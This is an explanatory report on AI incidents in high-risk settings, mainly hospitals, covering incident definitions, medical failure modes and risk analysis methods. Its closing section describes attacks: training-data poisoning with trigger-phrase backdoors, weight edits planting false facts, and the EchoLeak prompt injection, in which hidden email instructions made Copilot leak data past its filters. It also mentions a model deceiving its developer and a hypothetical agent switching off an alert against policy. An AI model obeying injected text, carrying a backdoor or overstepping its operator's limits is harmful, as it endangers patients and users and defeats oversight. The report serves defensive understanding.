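# Security and safety harms from AI systems in high-risk settings: failure modes, incident reporting and mitigation

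## What counts as a high-risk setting, a harm and an incident

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now monitor hospital patients, steer vehicles on public roads, control industrial equipment and operate inside government networks. An error in one of these systems, or an attack on it, can hurt people or stop an essential service. Those responsible for such a system must find out how it can fail, limit the damage, notice trouble, report it, trace the cause and check that the repair holds. People in aviation, medicine and computer security were doing this work long before AI arrived, and each field has its own terms for it. Those who write rules for AI have borrowed from all three fields, not always consistently, so one body may call an event an "incident" while another calls it a "hazard" and a third doesn't classify it at all.

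A high-risk setting is one where an AI system's error can cause death, injury, loss of liberty or the failure of an essential service. The setting matters more than the technology, because much the same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or chest X-rays.

Suppose a hospital uses a deterioration alert, software that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and pages the ward staff when someone is getting worse. One evening the supplier installs an update, and overnight the alert stops paging staff. At four in the morning a nurse notices that a patient is grey and breathing fast. She calls a doctor, and the patient gets treatment in time.

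### The EU's definition of high risk

The European Union included a version of the idea in its AI Act of 2024. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises the list as covering biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. The second is to be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, when an outside body must assess the product before it goes on sale. The deterioration alert would be high-risk in this second way if it counts as a medical device that needs such an assessment.

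Software counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them, regardless of its maker's intent. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the examples of a camera system that stops a robot when a person steps into its cell, and a lift controller that its maker may have built only for efficiency but that could injure someone if it malfunctioned. A music recommender in a toy meets neither test. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers amended the wording in July 2026 but kept both tests.

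The high-risk class only roughly matches the settings where AI is dangerous. Both routes into the class start from the supplier's intended use, so a general chatbot may fall outside it even when a doctor relies on the chatbot for a drug dose, which is a high-risk setting. The list also includes uses such as recruitment, where the concern is discrimination rather than injury. Unless a listed system profiles people, its supplier may exempt it by judging that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The supplier must document and register that judgement but does not need an authority's approval first. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) suggests that the Commission's draft guidelines may leave less room for this exemption than many suppliers expect.

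The EU AI Act has some large gaps. Only a few of its articles apply directly to a group of products that includes cars, trains and aircraft, and the duty to report serious incidents is not one of them. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is therefore a matter for vehicle law. The Act also excludes military and national-security systems, as well as testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The main duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

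### The people and organisations involved

The Act also names the parties involved, in the European Commission's *Article 3*. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. In the invented case, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that wrote its own alert and put it into service under its own name would be both. Regulators are the public bodies that supervise providers and deployers. Under the Act these are mostly national authorities, but the Commission's AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The affected person is the patient, who did not choose the software or its settings and may not know that it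 exists.

Other bodies use the same words more loosely. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, follows the editorial rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Under these rules, a "deployer" can be anyone who intentionally used the system, including an attacker such as a fraudster who clones a voice.

### Safety harm and security harm

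If the alert went silent because the update contained a bug, any injury that follows is a safety harm, because the system failed without an attacker. If an intruder planted the faulty update, the injury is a security harm, because someone deliberately attacked the system or turned it against its users. The nurse sees the same blank screen in both cases, but the hospital must respond differently. A bug stays where it is until someone fixes it, while an intruder who is still inside the network may try something else.

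European law has a separate definition of "incident" for each tradition, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes both. The medical device rules define an incident as a malfunction or a decline in a device's performance, including user errors due to its design. NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, defines it as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. The silent alert is arguably an incident under both definitions, whether or not an intruder caused it, because an alert that reaches nobody is an unavailable service.

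The founders of the AI Incident Database chose the word "incident" because they wanted one term for harm, whether or not somebody intended it. According to the database's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" left out intended harm, while "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" did not describe events.

### Hazard, near miss and incident

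A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to harm. The faulty update was a hazard as soon as it arrived, before any patient got worse. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the one the nurse stopped. In the simplest sense, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by contrast, treats near misses as incidents, and reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Five examples show how much definitions can differ.

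The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sets out its terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The AI Incident Database has its own terms, and the AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several definitions, including the one in California's law SB 53, which applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The newest definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guidance covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through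 tools such as a browser or a terminal, and calls them "super intelligence" (SI) agents.

| Body or law, and term | What has to happen | Does unrealised harm count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: "AI incident" | An AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | No. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard" |
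| AI Incident Database: "AI incident" | Someone alleges harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, and an AI system played an important part in it | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health; to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; or to serious harm to property or the environment | No |
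| California SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Someone tampers with or steals a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and death or injury results; a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm; loss of control of a model causes death or injury; or a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | Only for deception |
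| NIST, NSA and CISA: "SI control incident" | An agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and that breach limits the operator set | Yes. No harm is necessary |

The agencies also define an "SI control near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The term is easy to misread because it means that an agent almost overstepped its limits, whereas a near-miss in a hospital means that a patient was almost injured.

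### The silent alert under each definition

The near miss in the hospital was not an incident under the OECD's definition, because nobody was harmed. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, and this one is a "serious AI hazard" because the patient could plausibly have died.

The AI Incident Database's editors would probably accept the hospital case as an incident. For an event to count as near harm, Atherton and McGregor require a chain of events that could readily have produced harm and a factor outside the system, not a built-in safeguard, that broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The nurse seems to be an outside factor, like the worker. But under the guide, human operators and workflows can also be parts of an AI system. If the hospital had introduced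 bedside checks every two hours to cover for failed alerts, an editor could argue that a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. The database also includes only publicly documented events, so the case would be left out if neither the hospital nor a newspaper had published anything about it.

Under the AI Act, this appears not to be a serious incident. The silence was a malfunction, and the European Commission's draft guidance lists temporary downtime as an example, but none of the four outcomes followed. The disruption was not irreversible, which in the draft means something like the permanent loss of patient records. However, the draft counts a longer hospital stay, or unplanned treatment to prevent a life-threatening illness, as "serious harm to health". If the delay kept the patient in intensive care for two extra nights, the event could be a serious incident even though the nurse saved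 the patient's life.

SB 53 does not cover the case because the alert is not a frontier model. The control-incident definition does not cover it either, because the alert is not an agent and it failed to act rather than taking an action nobody asked for.

If the nurse had come an hour later and the patient had died, the case would be a serious incident under the OECD's definitions, not a hazard. The AI Incident Database would change its entry from near harm to harm, or add the case if an editor had left it out because of the bedside check. The case would also become a serious incident under the AI Act, provided that the malfunction was at least a likely cause. Under the draft, the test is whether the death would have happened as it did without the malfunction. Indirect causes count, such as a doctor missing a condition because software had rated the patient low-risk. Unexpected errors by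 users are excluded, so it would matter whether the supplier's update or a mistake by hospital staff had silenced the alert.

Even if the answer is yes, the effect is limited. For medical devices, the text in the European Commission's *Article 73* restricts notification under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, so a death like this one falls under the medical device rules instead. The death makes no difference under SB 53 or the control-incident definition.

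The agencies' definition would apply if an AI agent run by the hospital's IT department had switched the alert off on its own, against hospital policy, to cut down on notifications. That would be a control incident even if no patient was harmed. If the agent did it because an attacker had hidden instructions in an email it was processing, a technique known as prompt injection, NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the action as instructed and the attack as the primary cause, which makes it a cybersecurity incident. The agencies distinguish the two by whether an AI system is the source of the incident or a system or its information is the target.

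### What depends on the choice

How an incident is defined determines which events are logged. A hospital that records only events with actual harm will have no entry for the night the nurse stepped in, and so less reason to examine the update before it fails again. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. The European Commission argues for a narrow definition in its draft guidance because, without a filter for seriousness, authorities would receive a stream of reports that call for no action. This is a good reason to limit what is reported to regulators, but a much weaker one for limiting a hospital's own records.

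Legal duties also depend on the wording. Because SB 53 includes deception, a developer may have to report an event before it has hurt anyone. Without that clause, the duty would begin only with actual harm. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, according to Sidhu and colleagues, tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and the final version adopts California's definition. The National Law Review predicts that the agencies' voluntary definitions will also shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

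Counting incidents is harder still. Suppose the supplier had sent the same update to forty hospitals, the alert had failed in all of them, and patients had died in two. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure like this is one incident or many. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", so counting one incident is defensible. Counting deaths gives two. The AI Incident Database has a category for distinct incidents in which the same system fails for similar reasons with similar harm, so an editor could count forty if each hospital had its own near miss or death. Different counting rules could therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of forty, even if no event was overlooked.

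## Finding out how a system can fail in ordinary use

A faulty update silenced the invented hospital's alert. Such an alert can also fail while its code runs exactly as the supplier intended, for example because the hospital's patients differ from those whose records the supplier used to build it. A failure mode is a specific way in which a system departs from its intended behaviour, and a hospital needs a list of failure modes before it can decide what to test. The seven below can occur without an attacker. The cases all come from medicine, where US law requires manufacturers to report many faults.

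### Seven failure modes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Prediction software relies on patterns in past records, such as a fast pulse and a high white-cell count often coming before sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs and can kill. Those patterns weaken if the patients change or the same signs start to mean something else. In 2020, alerts from a sepsis model in US hospitals more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, because the software did not reliably distinguish the virus from bacterial sepsis. The shift can also be gradual. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a model in national use at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans. Its false alarms increased over time, and the share of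 its alarms that were right fell.

A badly chosen target is harder to spot, because the software may predict it very well. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the system on a measurable substitute, or proxy. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that one program for managing the health of large groups of patients used spending as a proxy for medical need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, so low spending can make a sick person who rarely gets treatment appear healthy.

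Some systems produce wrong output that looks as certain as correct output. Image software returns a number even for a scan unlike anything in its training data, and a language model writes bad advice as fluently as good advice. One device described in the US reports uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the arteries of the heart. For a patient who had just had a heart attack, it returned values of 0.83 and 0.92, which indicated no serious narrowing. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74, and the patient then had an emergency procedure.

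The best field evidence on how language models fail in ordinary use comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully dealt with. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the software. This is reassuring about the average patient, but a two-week trial of this size could easily miss a rare serious injury.

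A sound model can still produce wrong results if its input data is faulty. In one US case, the user of an ultrasound machine had replaced the manufacturer's image settings with their own. The scan did not show that a heart valve was leaking badly, treatment was delayed, and the patient died, although nobody could say how much the delay contributed. Input can also be wrong more often for some patients than for others. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, miss low oxygen more often in Black patients, and any alert that uses their readings inherits the error.

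Integration faults arise between systems. An AI tool depends on other software to supply the right scan and return the result to the right patient. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists recalls (formal corrections or withdrawals by a manufacturer) over scans that systems lost or sent to several patients, images that could come out flipped, and software that might bring up another patient during a comparison. The AI component may have worked perfectly in all of these cases.

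Updates belong in the same group because they can change a system after the hospital has tested it. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, sorted 162 US recalls by recorded cause. Software design accounted for 68 (42%) and software changes for only seven. Chen and colleagues call the contribution of changes substantial, but seven cases seem too few to support that. The true number may be higher, because manufacturers were still investigating another 37 recalls and updates may have introduced some of the design faults.

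In a silent outage, the system stops working and nobody can tell, because a working alarm is also quiet when the patient is well. After a partial electrical reset, one of the recalled devices in Lin and colleagues could no longer detect or report abnormally slow heartbeats and pauses in the rhythm.

The last failure mode is use outside the intended purpose. Five people in the US reports consulted a consumer heart monitor while having a heart attack, and it displayed "normal sinus rhythm". The result may well have been correct, because the device detects irregular rhythms and a heart can beat regularly during a heart attack. One user, who had a completely blocked artery, put off going to hospital because of the result and thought the delay had probably made the damage worse. People can easily make the same mistake with a general chatbot, which will answer a question about chest pain even if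 its provider has never tested it for medical use.

### Why rare conditions produce so many false alarms

An alarm can also become much less trustworthy without any change in how well it detects a condition. Sensitivity and specificity usually describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the alarm sounds, and specificity is the share of people without it for whom the alarm stays quiet. Staff who hear an alarm also need to know the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value), which depends on how common the condition is (its prevalence).

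Suppose an alarm with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition it is meant to detect. The alarm sounds for 90 of those 100 patients. It also sounds for 10% of the other 900, which is another 90 patients, so half of the 180 alarms are correct.

Now move the same software to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the condition. It sounds for nine of them and for 99 of the 990 others. Nine of 108 alarms are right, or about 8%. The general formula is:

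share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For half the alarms on the second ward to be correct again, the supplier would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.1%. A hospital that extends an alert from intensive care to all its wards may therefore overwhelm staff with false alarms, even if the supplier's accuracy figures still hold. Those figures may not hold, because patients on ordinary wards often have milder, less obvious disease.

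### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis prediction model used by hundreds of US hospitals had several of these problems. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018. It calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes throughout a hospital stay, and Epic suggested that hospitals alert staff at a threshold between five and eight.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

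In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used. They reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The AUROC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of six, the software flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the patients with sepsis whom the software identified, and only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time.

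The gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came largely from what Epic's model was trained to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on that definition predicts the sepsis that doctors have noticed, and doctors sometimes miss it. Singh objected that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

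Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, pursued the question of timing with 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the AUROC three times, each time with fewer of the scores:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
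| Only scores from before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture or antibiotics | 0.47 |

The last figure is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria, and the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Researchers call this label leakage, because the input contains traces of the answer. An alert that follows the doctor's order gives the doctor no new information. Some of the drop may instead have occurred because patients' records held much less data early in the stay.

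Other hospitals got different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of these studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. This looks like distribution shift between hospitals, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work well at another.

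Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians appeared to recognise sepsis, so the new version had largely fixed the original's main weakness.

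False alarms remained common. Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each health system so that the software caught 60% of sepsis cases, and between 13% and 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. That share depends partly on how common sepsis is. The software had a higher AUROC at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.92 against 0.85) and raised false alarms for fewer of the patients without sepsis (4% against 12%). Yet a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts was right (20% against 26%), because only 1.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 6.4% in Oregon.

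The new version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a stay if no blood count is available, so the researchers discarded them on Epic's advice. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the health system. At the University of Michigan, where the figure was 30%, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases.

Staff saw the new alerts during the study, so an alert may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then counted as evidence of sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The study was not designed to test whether the alerts save lives. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using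 the original.

### What 266 device reports describe

Reports from hospitals and manufacturers cover failures anywhere in a device, not just the predictive accuracy that the sepsis studies measure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about machine-learning devices between 2015 and October 2021. Patients were harmed in 43 (16%). Another 175 (66%) described hazards, and 11 (4%) described near misses, such as somebody noticing a calculated overdose before giving it. The most common harm was extra X-ray exposure when staff had to repeat a failed scan.

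The algorithm was the main problem in only 25 of the 266 reports (about 9%). In 218 (82%), the main problem was acquiring the data. In 203 of these, the device captured no data at all, often because of a mechanical fault such as a broken part or a scan that stopped halfway. A single model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, so these proportions are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Without that machine, algorithm errors could make up as much as 30% of the remaining reports.

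Only 18 reports (7%) involved problems with how people used the devices, but ten of those involved harm, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Reports of use problems were thus about four times as likely to involve harm. In one case, someone planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop screen moved the target with an accidental click, and the colleagues who approved the plan did not notice. The patient received the first treatment in the wrong place, though the report mentions no lasting consequences.

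The fourfold difference should be treated with some caution because it rests on 18 reports, and people probably report a harmless slip less readily than a broken machine. Manufacturers also filed 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in blaming the user. Several wrote that the device had worked as designed and the user had made an error, including in cases where the heart monitor had given a reassuring result to someone having a heart attack. The labels can also mislead in the other direction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood glucose monitor with 231 reports under "malfunction", many of which turned out to concern user mistakes such as expired test strips. Whether a confusing screen counts as a device problem or a use problem depends partly on who fills in the form. Because such databases have gaps, these figures also can't be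 used as rates of harm.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Past reports only cover failures that have already happened. Engineers have older methods for finding failures in advance, and two of them suit AI systems reasonably well.

Suppose a hospital buys a stroke triage tool that analyses head CT scans as they come in. If the tool detects a blockage in a large artery, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and pages the stroke team. The radiologist still reads every scan, but may reach the unflagged ones an hour later.

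Engineers working for the US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process, and asks of each one how it could fail, what would cause that and what would follow. The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood, and for how hard it would be to detect before it does damage. Multiplying the ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team starts with the highest. For the triage tool, part of the worksheet might look like this, with invented ratings:

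| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | Misses a blocked artery | Scan waits its turn, no page | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Link from the scanner | Scan never reaches the tool | Scan waits its turn, no page | 8 | 4 | 7 | 224 |
| Patient matching | Page carries the wrong patient's name | Team goes to the wrong bed | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
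| Paging service | Page does not arrive | Team learns of the stroke only from the radiologist | 7 | 3 | 3 | 63 |

The worksheet is useful for turning a concern into a task that someone can be assigned. If staff sent a test scan through the system every hour, the link would break just as often, but they would soon know when it did. The team might then lower the detection rating from 7 to 2, reducing the product from 224 to 64.

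The scores are less reliable than they look because the ratings multiplied to produce them are opinions. The wrong-patient failure scores 72, and so would a minor nuisance with ratings of 3, 6 and 4. A sensible team examines every severe failure, whatever its score.

A more serious limitation of FMEA is that it starts from parts that fail, so its worksheet has no obvious row for harm that occurs when no part has failed. Suppose the hospital first uses the tool only for patients with suspected stroke and later extends it to every head scan. The software is as accurate as before, but blocked arteries are much rarer among these scans, so most pages are false alarms and the stroke team starts to respond more slowly. Patients with bleeding in the brain, which the tool was not built to detect, also wait longer each time a flagged scan moves ahead of theirs.

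### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even if every part works. The method treats safety as a control problem. People and machines give instructions and get information back, and an unsafe instruction can cause an accident.

The analysis has four steps. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or disability from late treatment, and the dangerous condition is an urgent scan that waits too long. Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows what each person or system controls and what information they get back. The tool controls the order of the list, the radiologist the diagnosis, the stroke team the treatment, and the provider the updates. Hospital managers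 decide which scans go through the tool.

In the third step, the team takes each instruction in the drawing and asks in which circumstances it would be unsafe. For the instruction "move this scan to the top", the standard prompts give:

| Prompt | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A scan with a blocked artery stays where it is |
| Given when it does harm | A scan without a blockage overtakes a patient with bleeding in the brain |
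| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The flag appears after the radiologist has gone on to a long series of other scans |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The flag disappears at the change of shift, before anyone has read the scan |

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe case could happen, paying special attention to people's mistaken beliefs and incorrect information in the machines. Suppose the link from the scanner breaks. The radiologist sees a scan without a flag and assumes the tool found nothing, when the tool never received the scan. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that assumption more likely. FMEA found the broken link too, but STPA also shows why nobody would notice it and suggests a different repair, which is to make the list distinguish "analysed, nothing found" from "not analysed".

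The same step identifies uses outside the intended purpose. The FDA has warned that healthcare staff may not know the intended use of imaging software for blocked brain arteries, and that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis. In the drawing, an example of this misuse is a radiologist who assumes a scan is normal because the software didn't flag it, and who gets no information that would correct the mistake.

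STPA has weaknesses too. It does not rank scenarios, so a hospital with money for three repairs needs another way to choose among forty. It also depends heavily on the drawing. If an outside company reads the scans at night and the drawing leaves it out, the team will not discover that the company's staff cannot see the flags. Because the drawing shows the tool as a single box, the team may overlook problems inside it, such as flipped images. An FMEA team would probably find these while going through the image processing line by line. A hospital with enough time could use STPA to find the dangerous interactions, then FMEA on the parts that matter most.

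Neither method can establish that the tool misses more blockages on one make of scanner than on another. Someone has to run the software on scans from both. Similarly, a careful analyst might have suspected that doctors' orders were revealing the answer to the sepsis model, but someone had to compare the model's scores with the times of those orders to show that it was not useful without them.

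## Protecting the system from attackers

Running the triage tool on scans from two makes of scanner would show how often it fails in ordinary use. A low failure rate there is weak evidence of safety under attack, because if the tool fails on one image in a million, an attacker will look for that image and supply it.

Attackers can reach an AI system at several points between the collection of its training data and its daily use.

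| Attack | What the attacker needs | Possible effect in a high-risk setting | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A way to publish false material where developers collect data | A medical chatbot repeats planted errors | Experiments |
| Altered inputs | Access to what a camera sees, or to an image before the software reads it | A vehicle misreads a road sign | Mostly experiments |
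| Prompt injection | A way to put text in front of a language model, such as an email | An assistant leaks patient records | Demonstrations on commercial products |
| Compromised components | Access to a model, software library or update before the customer installs it | A patient alert stops paging staff | Real attacks on ordinary software, experiments on medical language models |
| Theft of the model or its data | Entry to the provider's servers, or permission to send the model many queries | Patient records leak, or the attacker gets a copy to practise on | Recovery of training text from a commercial model |

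### Poisoned training data

Developers of language models collect much of their training text from the open internet, so anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how little false text an attacker would need. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by replacing some of it with medical misinformation written by a language model.

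Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model processes) made models more likely to produce harmful medical text. In the experiment on vaccines, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as reporting that harmful content rose by 4.8% in that experiment and that the 2,000 false articles cost five dollars to generate. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose its model by these scores would not have detected the poisoning.

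*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* found a modest effect, measured in passages of text, not in decisions about patients. Its supplement describes small models, of 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, that the researchers trained themselves, although a summary from NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets.

Larger models may not be safer from poisoned training data. In experiments by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents planted in the training data taught models to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. If that also holds for more dangerous behaviour, an attacker would need no more documents to poison a larger model, and its developer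 would have more data to search for them. A subtle change in medical advice may be harder to plant than gibberish, but gibberish is easy to notice.

Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. A second language model breaks each answer into simple claims, such as "this drug treats that disease", and software looks for each claim in a database of 416,302 medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that percentage with the share of flags that are right, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was wrong. The check would probably also flag true claims about a new treatment until somebody added the treatment to the database.

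### Altered inputs, compromised components and theft

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that software misclassifies it. Road signs are an obvious target because anyone can reach them. Hospital scans are harder to reach, and an intruder who can already alter files on the hospital's network has simpler ways to do damage, such as deleting them. Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that variants of simple, known attacks regularly break defences published at leading conferences.

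Few hospitals build their own models, which makes third-party components a risk. A hospital might download a model that one group released and another adapted for medicine. Either group, or an intruder in its systems, could have altered the model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights planted false biomedical facts in it. The researchers confirmed the effect with 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed normally on other biomedical tasks.

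The usual defence is a digital signature, which lets the hospital check that a file comes from the named publisher and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. This would protect against an intruder who swapped the deterioration alert's update on its way to the hospital, but not against one who tampered with it on the supplier's systems before it was signed. That happened in 2020, when attackers put malicious code into an update that the US company SolarWinds then signed and sent to its customers. A signature also doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because a provider that doesn't know about the poisoning will still sign the model.

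Theft can mean copying the model's weights from a server, or recovering private training data by prompting the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the *New York Times*, which found that an OpenAI model could reproduce many of the newspaper's articles. A model trained on patient letters could leak them in the same way. A thief can also use a stolen copy of a model to prepare other attacks, testing thousands of inputs on it without the provider noticing.

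### Prompt injection and EchoLeak

A language model receives both its user's request and the documents it is working on as text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from other content. An attacker who can get the model to read a document can therefore try to control it by putting instructions in that document. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in database software by enforcing a strict format for commands, but natural language has no such format.

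The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that an attacker needed no account and only had to send the employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, hidden instructions in the email made it put confidential details in a link in its answer. The employee's software loaded the link without a click, which sent the details to the attacker. Anything Copilot could read on the employee's behalf was potentially exposed.

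The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, a second filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved websites. Aim Labs, the security researchers who discovered the flaw, reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything, and the details became public on 11 June.

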